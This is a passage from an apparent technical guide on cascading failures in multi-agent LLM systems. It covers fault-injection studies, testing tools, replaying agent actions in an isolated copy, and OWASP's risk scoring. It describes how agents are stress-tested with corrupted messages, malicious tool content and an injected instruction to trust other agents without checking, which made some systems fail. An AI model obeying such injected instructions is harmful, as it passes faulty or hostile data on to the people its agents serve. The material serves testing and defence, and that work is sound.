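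The value of a second route therefore depends on where faults occur. In the main experiment, where five of the six faults affected the evidence handoff, the flat system's advantage was about 50 points. In a separate comparison that gave more weight to requests and observations, its net advantage was 17.5 to 23.4 points. A company whose messages mostly fail earlier in the work would gain even less.

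The branch also did little to reduce silent failures. In runs with complete records, the flat system failed 32.1% of the time and the sequential one 94.6%, but silent failures occurred in 16.6% and 17.6% of runs respectively. Silent failures therefore make up about half of the flat system's failures and under a fifth of the sequential system's. The flat system's share is higher because the branch prevented most of the visible failures, so it isn't evidence that the branch made silent failures more common.

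Changing the model helped much less than changing the topology. On a common set of 1,408 cases, switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes rescued almost entirely different cases. Even a model that makes better use of its information cannot use evidence that never reached it.

This comparison somewhat favours topology, because the experimenters built a branch that their faults could not reach. They also tested only three models from two developers, and a more capable model might more often notice missing information and ask for it. Still, *MAESTRO* also found that a stronger model did not reliably make a multi-agent system more accurate.

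Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents discuss a question and agree on an answer, and reached a similar conclusion about information. They gave the same questions to set-ups that differed in one respect, and injected no faults. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Adding a hierarchy made the agents change their minds less often but did not significantly reduce failures.

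### What the protection study repaired

Zhou and colleagues used 1,098 further runs to test two kinds of protection. Execution protection resends missing requests and discards duplicates, so that an intended action happens exactly once. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the information the task requires and, if not, fetches it again.

Without protection, 106 runs failed. Execution protection alone prevented 72 of these failures, and evidence protection alone prevented only the other 34. Execution protection raised the success rate from 0% to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice, and evidence protection raised it from 55.6% to 100% when content was missing. A team that adds only automatic retries would fix the visible failures but leave most of the silent ones.

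Those perfect scores come from one family of tasks. In a smaller test on the forum tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. Runs without faults also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the protection undid the fault's damage but did not make the agents better at the task.

A correct final result can also conceal errors along the way. In one test without protection, the flat system completed every faulted run, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted bad evidence at an intermediate step. The runs still succeeded because the deciding agent had a second route. In debates without injected faults, Pitre and colleagues similarly found at least one error in 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful runs. If the deciding agent later loses its second route, perhaps because someone simplifies the workflow to save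 money, the hidden errors will start to affect final results, and a team that scores only those results would have no warning.

Evidence recovery works only while some undamaged source remains within reach. The researchers tested this limit by extending the same fault to more and more deliveries, with 18 runs in each condition:

- When the fault affected only the first evidence handoff, protection raised the sequential system from 0 successes to 18.
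- When it also affected the deliveries that were supposed to repair the damage, the sequential system stayed at 0. The flat system still succeeded 18 times, thanks to its other branch.
- When it reached every route, neither system succeeded once, with or without protection.

Sending another copy of corrupted evidence does not help, because the copy contains the same error. The agent has to go back to the source, for example by reading the web page again. Even if every run was independent, 18 successes out of 18 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, by the same calculation used for the manufacturer's 300 clean runs.

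The check added little overhead. The system fetched evidence again only after a message failed the check, which saved two web requests per clean run (13% to 15%) compared with fetching it every time, without reducing the success rate.

### From faulted runs to deployment risk

These rates are all conditional on a fault being present, so they do not mean that four out of five runs of a deployed system will fail. To estimate how often such faults will cause failures in use, a team has to multiply the rates by how often the faults occur, as with the manufacturer's planted misreading.

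Suppose that one message in 1,000 has a fault like those in the study, and that each task needs five messages between agents. About 0.5% of tasks would then have at least one fault (1 − 0.999^5), or about 50 a month for a company that runs 10,000 tasks a month. At the study's average failure rate of 80.2%, about 40 of those tasks would fail, and if 20.7% of the failures were silent, about eight wrong results a month would go out without a warning. The company would have about 48 failures a month at the sequential system's failure rate and about 24 at the flat system's. A few of these tasks would have failed anyway, so the faults would cause slightly fewer failures than these figures.

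The assumed fault rate matters far more than any other number in this calculation, and there is little to base it on. *The Tale of Errors in Microservices* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11 billion calls between services at Uber and found that 0.9% returned an error. At that rate, about 440 of the 10,000 tasks would encounter a fault and about 350 would fail. But many of the errors at Uber did no lasting harm, since about 29% of successful requests contained at least one. Uber's services are also conventional software, and the figure covers only errors that the software reported, so it does not show how often a message between agents arrives with a piece missing and nobody notices.

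Reports from developers do not provide a rate either. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sorted 944 problems reported to 21 open-source projects and found that problems with orchestration and execution were the most common. People do not report runs that go well, so the total number of runs is unknown.

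The number of silent failures also depends on the mix of faults. If all 50 affected tasks in the illustration involved partial content, about 33 would fail silently each month, whereas the expected number would be close to zero if they all involved a missing evidence handoff. A team therefore needs to know how often each fault occurs, and it can multiply that rate by the share of runs with the same fault that failed silently in its own simulation.

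Message faults are also only one source of failure. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the failure began in what the agents share, such as messages and handoffs, in 11 runs and in an agent's own plans and beliefs in 71. Those runs took place in sandboxes, where network faults may be rarer than in deployment. The interceptor also does not tamper with the connection to the model provider, which can also fail. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the provider's content filter rejected a request and the coordinating agent crashed. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Other tools inject faults within agents as well as between them. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), for example, covers 15 types of fault.

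A company can begin to estimate its own fault rate during a pilot by saving each message as sent and as received, then counting how many differ. If 3,000 messages all arrive intact, the fault rate is probably no higher than about 0.1%. This estimate assumes that faults occur independently, which is doubtful because one outage can affect hundreds of messages within minutes. An outage may also cut off every source of undamaged evidence at once, and when that happened in the study, neither the second route nor the evidence check rescued any runs.

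## Fault-injection tools that developers run on their own systems

Zhou and colleagues used artificial tasks and three fixed topologies, so a company cannot infer its own failure rate from their results and has to inject faults into its own agents. Several tools published in 2026 let developers do this without rewriting the system. The tools differ in what they alter, and developers still have to decide what to inject and what counts as a pass.

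### A suite for a planner, a worker and a checker

Suppose an online shop uses three agents to handle refunds. A planner reads the customer's message and writes instructions, a worker looks up the order and calculates the refund, and a checker compares the refund with the shop's policy. If the checker approves, it calls a payment tool that sends the money.

The team begins by mapping what each agent depends on, including shared dependencies, which are easier to forget than the messages between agents. All three agents call the same model provider, and the checker gets all its information about the order from the worker. If the order database contains a wrong price, the worker will repeat it, and the checker will have nothing to compare it with.

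The team then chooses where to inject faults. Systems-theoretic process analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed for finding hazards in engineered systems, helps because it starts from actions that can do harm. For each action, the analyst asks what happens if the system fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. In the shop, the action that can do harm is the payment, which could go out without a valid approval, twice, before anyone has looked up the order, or not at all. The team works backwards from these outcomes to faults that could cause them.

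Fault-injection tests should include the steps at which one agent delegates work to another, even if those steps seem reliable. Richard, Frase and colleagues point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that delegation between agents increases the speed and scale of activity, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences.

| Injection point | Fault | Acceptable outcome |
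|---|---|---|
| Planner's instructions to the worker | The sentence limiting the refund to one damaged item is missing | The worker asks about the limit, or the checker refuses the refund |
| Order database's reply | The price is out of date | An agent notices the old date and looks up the current price |
| Order database's reply | The request times out | The worker tries again, then passes the case to a person |
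| Worker's message to the checker | A refund of $40 becomes $400 | The checker compares it with the order total and refuses |
| Checker's decision | A refusal becomes an approval | A rule outside the agents blocks the payment |
| Payment tool's reply | The reply is lost after the money has gone out | The system finds out that it has paid, and pays only once |

The team picks 100 past requests with known right answers and runs each one once under each of the six faults, for 600 runs. It also runs the full set twice without faults, adding 200 runs, because with only one such set it could mistake ordinary variation for harm caused by a fault. If the system handles 90% of requests correctly and all requests are equally hard, about 10% of those that succeeded in the first fault-free set will fail in the second. If about 10% of them also fail under a fault, that fault has done no measurable harm.

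As in the 29,000-run study, runs that never reach the fault should not count, and there can be many of them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, two faults could occur only when the agent called a particular tool, and they took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Counting every trial could make a fault that ruins every run it reaches appear to ruin only 71% of all runs.

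To trace how the fault spreads, the team records whether the wrong value is still present after each handoff. Suppose the worker uses the outdated price in 90 of 100 runs and the checker approves 81 of those refunds. The damage is 81 wrong payments, and the trace shows that the checker stopped only one wrong refund in ten. The team could give the checker its own access to current prices and rerun the same fault to see whether that helps. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, an extra agent that reviewed and corrected messages recovered up to 96.4% of errors, but a reviewer without current prices would be very unlikely to match that here.

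The team should write down its pass criterion before seeing any results. The shop might require that no run pays the wrong amount without raising an alarm, and that under each fault, at least 80% of the requests that succeed in clean runs still succeed or reach a person. Even if none of the 100 runs under a fault makes a wrong payment without raising an alarm, the true rate of such payments could be as high as about 3%. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises developers to require that a system pass such a suite of tests before release.

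*MAS-FIRE* defines three measures that show where a system's response to a fault breaks down. The occurrence rate is the share of faulted tasks in which the system reacts. The local success rate is the share of those reactions that repair the fault, and the success rate is the share of the same reactions that end with the whole task completed. Suppose the database times out in 100 runs. The worker reacts in 80 and obtains the record in 60, and 54 customers receive the right refund. The three rates are 80%, 75% (60 of 80) and 67.5% (54 of 80), and in six runs the refund went wrong even though the worker had repaired the fault.

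### MAST as a checklist

The six refund faults reflect one team's idea of what could go wrong, and failures from other systems can reveal gaps in the list. A common starting point is the MAST taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Meiklejohn (2026) summarises the study in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. The researchers annotated about 1,600 execution traces from seven frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%, and sorted the failures into 14 modes.

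| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
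| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

MAST describes how agents misbehaved, not what caused it, so a team cannot inject most of these modes directly. The team can go through the list and ask which fault might provoke each mode and whether the suite would detect it. The shop could deliver the same instruction twice to see whether the worker repeats steps. It could also delete the customer's first message halfway through the task to test for lost history, which the six faults don't cover.

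Dropping or shortening a message most directly imitates withheld information, ignored input and lost history, which together make up less than 6% of the failures. A test suite of only message faults would therefore leave out most of what went wrong in those frameworks. Meiklejohn thinks the failures between agents are the hardest to fix, because better prompts do little to help agents that misjudge what information the others need.

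### What happened when researchers ran the tools

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool for developers who already have a working system. Developers mark the points in their code where an agent starts a step, sends a message, or calls a tool or model. The tool records each run as a trace of these steps. At a marked point, it can delay, drop or shorten a message, or raise an error such as a timeout. It labels the affected step in the trace, so developers can compare a clean run with a faulted one step by step.

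The researchers ran 30 programming tasks five times in each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay in the planner's call to the model, and a one-second delay in the planner's message to the next agent. They measured amplification, the extra running time divided by the injected delay. In a two-agent demonstration, it averaged 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the message. In ChatDev, a framework whose agents design, write and test software, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, so runs with a one-second delay took about 48 to 59 seconds longer on average.

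The ChatDev figures are weak evidence of a cascade. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very long runs pulled up the averages, and the delay with the higher median had the lower average. A one-second pause also leaves the content of a message unchanged. ChatDev's agents may have exchanged more messages in some runs than in others. A second set of clean runs would show how much the running time varies without injected delays, but Seyedghorban and colleagues do not report one.

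*AgentChaos* (2026), by Tan, Sun and colleagues, alters the model provider's responses before the agents receive them. Its 65 configurations include errors, timeouts, and responses that are empty, cut short, garbled or wrongly structured. The researchers tested five agent systems with four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults lowered the success rate of MapCoder, a pipeline of planner, coder and debugger, by 34 to 49 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. AutoGen, in which a coder and an executor work in a loop, lost 7 to 21 points. Responses that were cut short or empty did more harm than errors, because systems typically retry after an error but continue when a response is incomplete or empty.

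*MAS-FIRE* uses a second language model to rewrite an agent's output so that it still reads well but has the wrong meaning, which tools that only delay, cut or garble messages cannot do. It can also corrupt the agents' prompts and duplicate or misdirect messages. Its developers tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. For each system, they took the tasks it completed without a fault and scored robustness as the percentage it still completed with one. When they made plans impossible to carry out, MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence, scored 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and sends doubtful answers back for correction, scored above 89% under planning faults with both models.

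An added instruction to trust other agents without checking reduced MetaGPT's score to 0%. In Table-Critic, DeepSeek-V3 kept 70.6% of its successes under the same fault, while GPT-5 kept only 6.3%. According to the paper, this is because GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly, including harmful ones. Two models in one system are too few to establish a general rule, but a team should rerun this test when it upgrades to a stronger model.

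MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated, looped or misdirected, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that most of their runs with injected faults failed. These results don't conflict, because MetaGPT's software filters out surplus messages, while most of the faults in their larger study removed or changed information the agents needed.

*MAS-FIRE* reports single trials, so its robustness score doesn't separate the effect of a fault from ordinary variation between runs. A second set of clean runs would correct this. Camel, a pair of agents that shop on an artificial website, completed only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 before any fault was injected. If all the tasks were equally hard, Camel would repeat only 37.8% of those successes in another clean run, so its robustness score would be 37.8% even without a fault. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the true baseline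 is higher, but nobody can tell how much of the shortfall from 100% in Camel's scores of 61% to 70% under one prompt fault came from the fault.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested single agents, so its results cannot show how faults spread between agents. Its scoring method is still worth copying. To score a flight booking, for example, the software reads the reservation record instead of asking a model whether the booking succeeded. In 1,280 runs with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, rewording the request lowered success from 96.9% to 88.1%, about as much as the injected tool faults did. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and an agent that reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

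### Bad data that arrives without an error

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) isolates the fault more strictly. It records every tool response in a clean run, then runs the agent again with exactly one of those responses changed. This removes variation in the replayed responses, though the model's own output can still vary. If the agent reacts by making a new call, that call goes to the real tool, so developers should work in a sandbox.

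Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The best configuration, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 and the weakest, with Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool visibly failed and 92% of those with malicious content, but only 48% of those in which a tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error. In one of these, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five configurations presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat the finding as a hypothesis.

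They also tried several repairs on the Llama agent. Automatic retries raised its passes from 3 to 10 out of 10 on both timeouts and permission refusals, but its passes on outdated data went from 4 to 3, since retrying does not update old data. Retries worked on permission refusals because the tool changes only one response, whereas a real server would probably refuse again. To test a lasting fault, a team has to inject it into every attempt.

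Small gains in these tests mean little because results can vary between runs. Without any repair, the Llama agent passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 when Mazumder and Lia reran the same suite as a baseline.

None of the five tools covers all six refund faults.

| Tool | What it alters | Refund faults it can imitate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| llmmas-otel | Messages, tool calls and model calls | Missing instruction, database timeout | Memory faults, fluent but wrong messages, automatic comparison of runs |
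| *AgentChaos* | Responses from the model | Missing instruction | Tool results and stored data |
| *MAS-FIRE* | Prompts, agents' outputs and message routes | Missing instruction, altered amount, reversed decision | Timeouts and lost replies |
| ReliabilityBench | Tool results and the wording of requests | Outdated price, database timeout | Handoffs between agents |
| AgentCheck | One tool response per run | Outdated price, database timeout | Handoffs between agents, combined faults |

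### Why retrying safely is not the same as recovering

The remaining refund fault is a reply that gets lost after the money has gone out. The agent cannot distinguish this from a payment that never happened, so it may retry and pay twice. Engineers usually prevent this by making the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. For example, the shop could number each refund and have the payment tool ignore any number it has already processed.

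Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested whether that is enough. He replayed 96 stored model responses from 24 constructed cases through software that carries out agents' actions, and injected ten kinds of fault, including a crash after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded it. He ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and separately recorded what actually happened at the target.

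The full version numbered each action, kept a log and, after a crash, queried the target to find out what had happened. In 200 trials with crashes or replayed requests, it never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Xu then switched off the query. The software still repeated no actions, but it could not establish whether the action had taken place in any of the 100 trials in which it crashed after acting. With the query on, it established this in all 100.

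The 100 out of 100 result follows largely from the design, because Xu's software reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and had no other way to find out what happened. If a payment service answers a repeated request with the original result, retrying is enough to find out. The full version also processed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version, and when faults interfered with saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases, so its rates are less useful than its distinction between avoiding duplicates and knowing what happened.

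In the shop example, a run with a lost reply should pass only if the customer receives one refund payment and the system records that it was made. A test that only counts payments would pass a system that pays once and then tells the customer the refund failed.

### How far to trust a model that labels the runs

The refund suite produces 800 traces, and few teams will read them all, so many use a language model to label them. Researchers report the reliability of such judges as accuracy or as Cohen's kappa, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a person's. Kappa corrects for chance and equals (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. If a person and a model each label 90% of runs "no warning", they will agree on 82% by chance, so an agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

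The judge used for MAST matched human experts with 94% accuracy, according to Meiklejohn. GPT-5 achieved a stronger result in *MAS-FIRE*, with a kappa of 0.94. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, the kappa between Claude Haiku 4.5 and two human annotators ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, about the same as between the two annotators (0.66 to 0.85).

Those labels mostly describe visible behaviour, such as whether an agent retried or gave a warning. Identifying the cause of a failure is much harder. In *AgentChaos*, existing diagnosis methods identified the type of fault less than 53% of the time, and recognised shortened responses, the most harmful type, in only 4.3% of cases. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) found that language models also had low accuracy at naming and locating faults in 275 traces. Giving the model a clean trace of the same task helped with some faults.

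A team that injects its own faults knows where they are, but it still has to find out whether the agents acted on them. AgentCheck's two scoring methods gave different results on this. Under fixed rules, the DeepSeek agent failed 12.5% of scenarios, while the judge labelled 55% of its runs as having treated faulty or malicious data as correct. Mazumder and Lia consider the judge's figure an upper limit but acknowledge that the rules can also be wrong. The shop can avoid most of this problem by checking the payment records. It can use a judge to decide whether the checker gave a warning, and have people label a sample of the same runs, including some that the judge passed.

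### Faults that nobody thought of

All of these tools inject only faults that someone has thought of. *MAS-FIRE* takes its 15 fault types from published studies. *AgentChaos* adapts a 2004 classification of faults in distributed computer systems. Mazumder and Lia adapted 56 scenarios from two earlier benchmarks and wrote the other 64. A language model can vary the wording of a planted error, but it works from a person's description of that error. If the shop has never considered that a customer might send two requests about one order, its test suite can pass every time without testing that case.

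A longer list of faults helps, but tests can still miss failures. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, and they argue that agents weaken all eight. One is that testers can define the range of a system's possible behaviour well enough to test a representative sample. Agents choose their own sources and tools, retain memory and may add further agents while running, so the system in use can differ from the one that passed the tests. Outputs that are valid separately can also conflict when the agents work together.

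Fuzzing generates large numbers of test inputs automatically, so it can reach cases that nobody listed. A coverage-guided fuzzer favours inputs that trigger new behaviour. *FLARE* (2026) applies this approach to multi-agent systems and describes two obstacles. The definition of correct behaviour is scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files, and nobody has formally described everything the agents might do. The fuzzer can therefore produce an unusual run without any reliable way to tell whether it was a failure. Developers can also let their agents run without injected faults, read the runs that go wrong and add each new failure to the test suite.

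Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims if they state the remaining uncertainty and make someone responsible for it. Testers could use the refund suite to show that no customer received more than the order total in 100 runs with an outdated price, but they cannot use it to show that the system is safe. Readers can see that the narrower claim does not cover two requests about one order.

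## OWASP's guidance: replaying recorded actions and scoring the risk before release

After injecting faults into its agents, a company still has to decide whether to release them and how much to let them do without approval. Two methods that grew out of the work of OWASP (2025), an open project that publishes free guidance on software security, can help with that decision. One replays the agents' recent actions in an isolated copy of the company's systems and counts the damage. The other is a severity score from 0 to 10, based almost entirely on expert judgement.

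### The eighth risk on the list

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten most critical security risks for applications built on agents. More than 100 contributors helped develop the list. Cascading failures are the eighth risk (ASI08). Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, defines them in *Agentic Security* as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and does more harm as each agent acts on it.

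Most of the other entries describe how faults start, for example through a hijacked goal, a leaked credential or a poisoned memory. ASI08 concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", according to an OWASP document quoted in *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide by the security company Adversa AI. A poisoned memory that misleads only the agent that reads it belongs under memory poisoning, but if other agents act on the result, it is also a cascading failure.

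Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and start shutting systems down. The outage would be the same if an intruder had planted the alert, so testers can inject a false alert without first working out how one might arise. A better detector would raise fewer false alerts, and a check between the alert and the shutdown would limit the damage from those that remain.

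Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training page for developers, compares such failures to James Reason's model of accidents, in which accidents happen when the holes in several layers of protection line up. In an invented case from Adversa AI, a customer types "$100,0" and a planning agent reads it as $1,000. A compliance agent checks the original amount against a $500 limit and approves. A risk agent then approves because the compliance agent did, and the customer loses $900. Neither agent compared the final payment with the customer's request.

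*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, presents the list as a response to real incidents. It names an incident or exploit for six of the ten risks, but not for cascading failures. The post supports treating cascades as a separate risk, but gives no evidence of how often they happen.

### Replaying a week of corrections

*Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary of the risk by the training company SecureFlag, advises companies to rerun recent agent actions in an isolated environment, often called a digital twin. Under this advice, a company would widen the agents' permissions only if the results stayed within a limit on the blast radius, meaning how far a failure spreads.

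Suppose a company has one agent that proposes corrections to customer records and another that answers customers' questions from the same records. A clerk approves or refuses each correction. The company wants to drop the clerk, and it decides in advance that the agents may change no more than 500 records a week. The replay could then go as follows:

1. The company saves a week of the agents' messages and tool calls, along with the clerk's decisions.
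2. It restores a copy of the customer database as it stood at the start of that week, with no connection to real customers or systems.
3. It repeats the recorded actions under the existing rule. The copy should end up matching the real database, and if it doesn't, something is missing from the copy or the log.
4. It restores the copy again and repeats the same actions under the proposed rule, so that the corrections the clerk refused now go through.
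5. It counts the changed records and compares the total with the limit.

If the agent proposed corrections to 1,900 different records and the clerk approved 300, the first replay, with the clerk, changes 300 records and the second, without the clerk, changes 1,900. The second figure is nearly four times the limit, so the company keeps the clerk's approval step. It could then try a narrower permission, such as letting the agent correct only postcodes, and replay the week again.

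SecureFlag does not suggest a figure for the limit. The company could base it on how many changes it can undo. If staff can check and restore 100 records a day, and the company wants to be able to reverse any mistake within five working days, the limit is 500 records. But one altered bank account may do more harm than 500 missing hyphens, so the company may want a separate limit for changes to bank details, possibly zero.

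The limit should also apply to the total, not to the increase from each new permission. If the company widens permissions five times and each step adds 400 changed records a week, every step stays below 500, but the total increase is 2,000. SecureFlag warns of a similar "governance drift", in which approvals gradually become more frequent and checks less frequent.

A replay can be wrong, so the company should enforce the same limit on the live system. SecureFlag recommends quotas and circuit breakers, which halt automated work when it exceeds a set amount. The replay also shows how often a quota of 500 would have interrupted legitimate work.

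### What a fixed recording leaves out

The recorded actions come from a week in which the clerk refused most corrections. When the second replay lets those corrections through, the database no longer matches what the agents saw at the time, and the recording doesn't show how they would have reacted to the difference.

Adversa AI describes a case in which this would matter. A data-quality agent removes the hyphen from a customer's surname. It later finds the altered name, has no memory of the change, and capitalizes the whole name. The customer service agent flags the capitals as an error, and the data-quality agent then joins the two surnames into one word. Nobody can now find the customer under her original name. If a clerk had refused the first correction, the recording would contain only that correction, and the replay would show only a missing hyphen. The limit on changed records would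 not catch the difference, because both versions alter one record. The company should also count how many times each record changes.

A replay can miss more of the harm when agents form a feedback loop. In another of Adversa AI's invented cases, a pricing agent raises prices when stock looks low, and an inventory agent orders less when prices rise. The pricing agent misreads 1,100 units as 1,000 and raises the price by 3%, which would look harmless in a replay that contained only that first rise. After ten rounds, the price has gone from $100 to $298 and orders have fallen by 76%.

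To see such reactions, the company has to run live agents in the copy, giving them the week's incoming requests and letting them decide what to do. This is the kind of cascade simulation that Reid and colleagues describe, starting from the company's own history. Live runs cost more than a fixed replay, and their results vary, so the team has to repeat them. A fixed replay gives the same result each time and needs no calls to a model. It makes sense to run the replay first, because the team can then revise a proposal that already breaks the limit before paying for live runs.

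Fixed recordings are also enough for some tests that do not require agents to make new choices, such as Xu's tests of repeated actions after a crash.

Even with live agents, the people and outside systems in the recording cannot react to what the agents do. For example, if the service agent fails to find a customer, she will probably write again, but the recording may contain only her thanks for a quick answer. The team therefore needs to simulate the customer from that point on.

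Most weeks also contain few serious faults, so the team can plant one, such as an import that wrongly puts 5,000 names in capitals. The team can then count the records the live agents alter before something stops them. According to the trade publication SC Media, the signs of a cascade that OWASP considers observable include rapid spread and spread between tenants (customer organisations). The team can measure both in the copy.

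### How AIVSS scores a cascade

Version 0.8 of AIVSS, a vulnerability scoring system from OWASP, lists cascading failures third among its own ten risks. Its scoring starts from CVSS 4.0, a standard that security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. A CVSS base score reflects how difficult an attack is and how much it harms the attacked system and the systems beyond it. AIVSS then adds points for features of the agents that could make the damage worse.

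In OWASP's example, an attacker sends a crafted message to a customer-facing agent. That agent passes it on, and the agents downstream go into error states, which damages data and interrupts service.

| Input | Possible values | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 0 to 10 | 7.1 |
| Sum of ten agent factors | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each factor | 8.0 |
| Threat multiplier | 0.50 for a theoretical attack, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, 1.00 if attackers are using it | 0.97 |
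| Mitigation factor | 0.67 for strong protection, 0.83 for partial, 1.00 for weak or none | 1.00 |

Six factors receive the full point: autonomy, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity and interaction with other agents. The other four receive half a point: tools, memory, changes of identity and self-modification.

The formula first takes the distance between the base score and 10, then fills part of it:

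Uplift = (10 − 7.1) × (8.0 / 10) × 0.97 = 2.2504

Score = (7.1 + 2.2504) × 1.00 = 9.3504, which rounds to 9.4

Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, so the agent features have moved the flaw up from High.

With these factors, the base score has little influence. Changing the base by one point changes the final score by only about 0.22, and even a base of zero would give 7.8, which is High. This limits the effect of an inconsistency in the example. The CVSS rating includes a severe loss of availability at the first agent, although according to the explanation this agent only passes the message on. Correcting the rating would lower the base score from 7.1, but the final score would stay Critical for any base of at least 5.4.

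OWASP scores one example for each of its ten risks. The scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. OWASP advises teams to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so for systems like these, the scores are little help in deciding which risk to deal with first. However, all ten examples assume weak or no protection, and scores for real systems with tested controls would vary more.

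### Judgement and measurement

None of the score's inputs has to come from a simulation. An assessor rates the attack and its harm, chooses a value for each factor from written descriptions, and decides whether a working exploit exists. The mitigation factor comes closest to requiring a test, because OWASP allows its lowest value only for protections that a team has validated and can enforce under real operating conditions.

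That value can lower the cascade in the example from Critical to Medium. The cascade scores 9.4 with weak protection, 7.8 with partial protection and 6.3 with strong protection. A simulation can supply the evidence for the value by injecting the same fault with and without the control. But OWASP does not say how well a control has to perform to count as strong. If 12 of 300 injected faults still spread, one assessor might call the protection strong and another might call it partial, unless the team has set a threshold beforehand. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional, agreed by the framework's designers and open to revision once companies report how well their protections work.

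The formula does not directly use the main results of a cascade simulation. It leaves out the share of faults that spread, the damage from a typical cascade and how often the first fault occurs. AIVSS would probably give the sequential and flat systems that Zhou and colleagues tested the same rating for interaction between agents, although the flat one failed about half as often. An assessor would score them differently only by counting the flat system's second route as a mitigation.

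The score can also miss changes that a replay is designed to catch. If a person had to approve every action in OWASP's example, the autonomy factor would be 0 instead of 1, and the score would fall from 9.4 to 9.1, which is still Critical. In the customer database, removing the same safeguard raised the number of changed records from 300 to 1,900.

The method is poorly suited to accidental failures. OWASP counts errors that a model makes without an attacker among the causes of cascades, but CVSS measures how an attacker reaches a system and what privileges the attack needs. The manufacturer's forecasting agent, for example, misread 10.5K as 105K without any attack. If an assessor imagined an attacker planting the false figure, the base score would reflect the difficulty of that attack, not the likelihood of the misreading.

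### Release gates without a cut-off

OWASP leaves the release decision to people. A senior governance board decides which kinds of agents the company may use, in which environments and with what minimum controls. A separate committee of security, privacy and engineering staff then classifies each system as High, Moderate or Low risk, using the AIVSS score and its own judgement. Systems classified as higher risk get deeper review and testing, and may need approval from the board or a release committee.

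OWASP sets no score that blocks a release. It also does not match the score's four bands to the three classes of risk, so two companies could classify the same score of 9.4 differently. Automated gates in a software release pipeline apply fixed criteria, like the replay's limit of 500 records. A committee can consider facts that the formula omits, such as whether the company can reverse the agents' actions, but it can also yield to pressure to release when a launch date is close. The company can reduce that risk by setting a written rule beforehand that no system with a Critical score goes live until it has passed a replay and a fault-injection test.

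OWASP asks companies to repeat the assessment when they add agents, tools, models, memory stores or outside connections, when new kinds of attack appear, and at scheduled reviews. It also asks them to consider how changes interact, since two additions that are safe separately may not be safe together. Its examples of a material change do not include wider permissions, so a company should add these to its own list of reasons to repeat the assessment.

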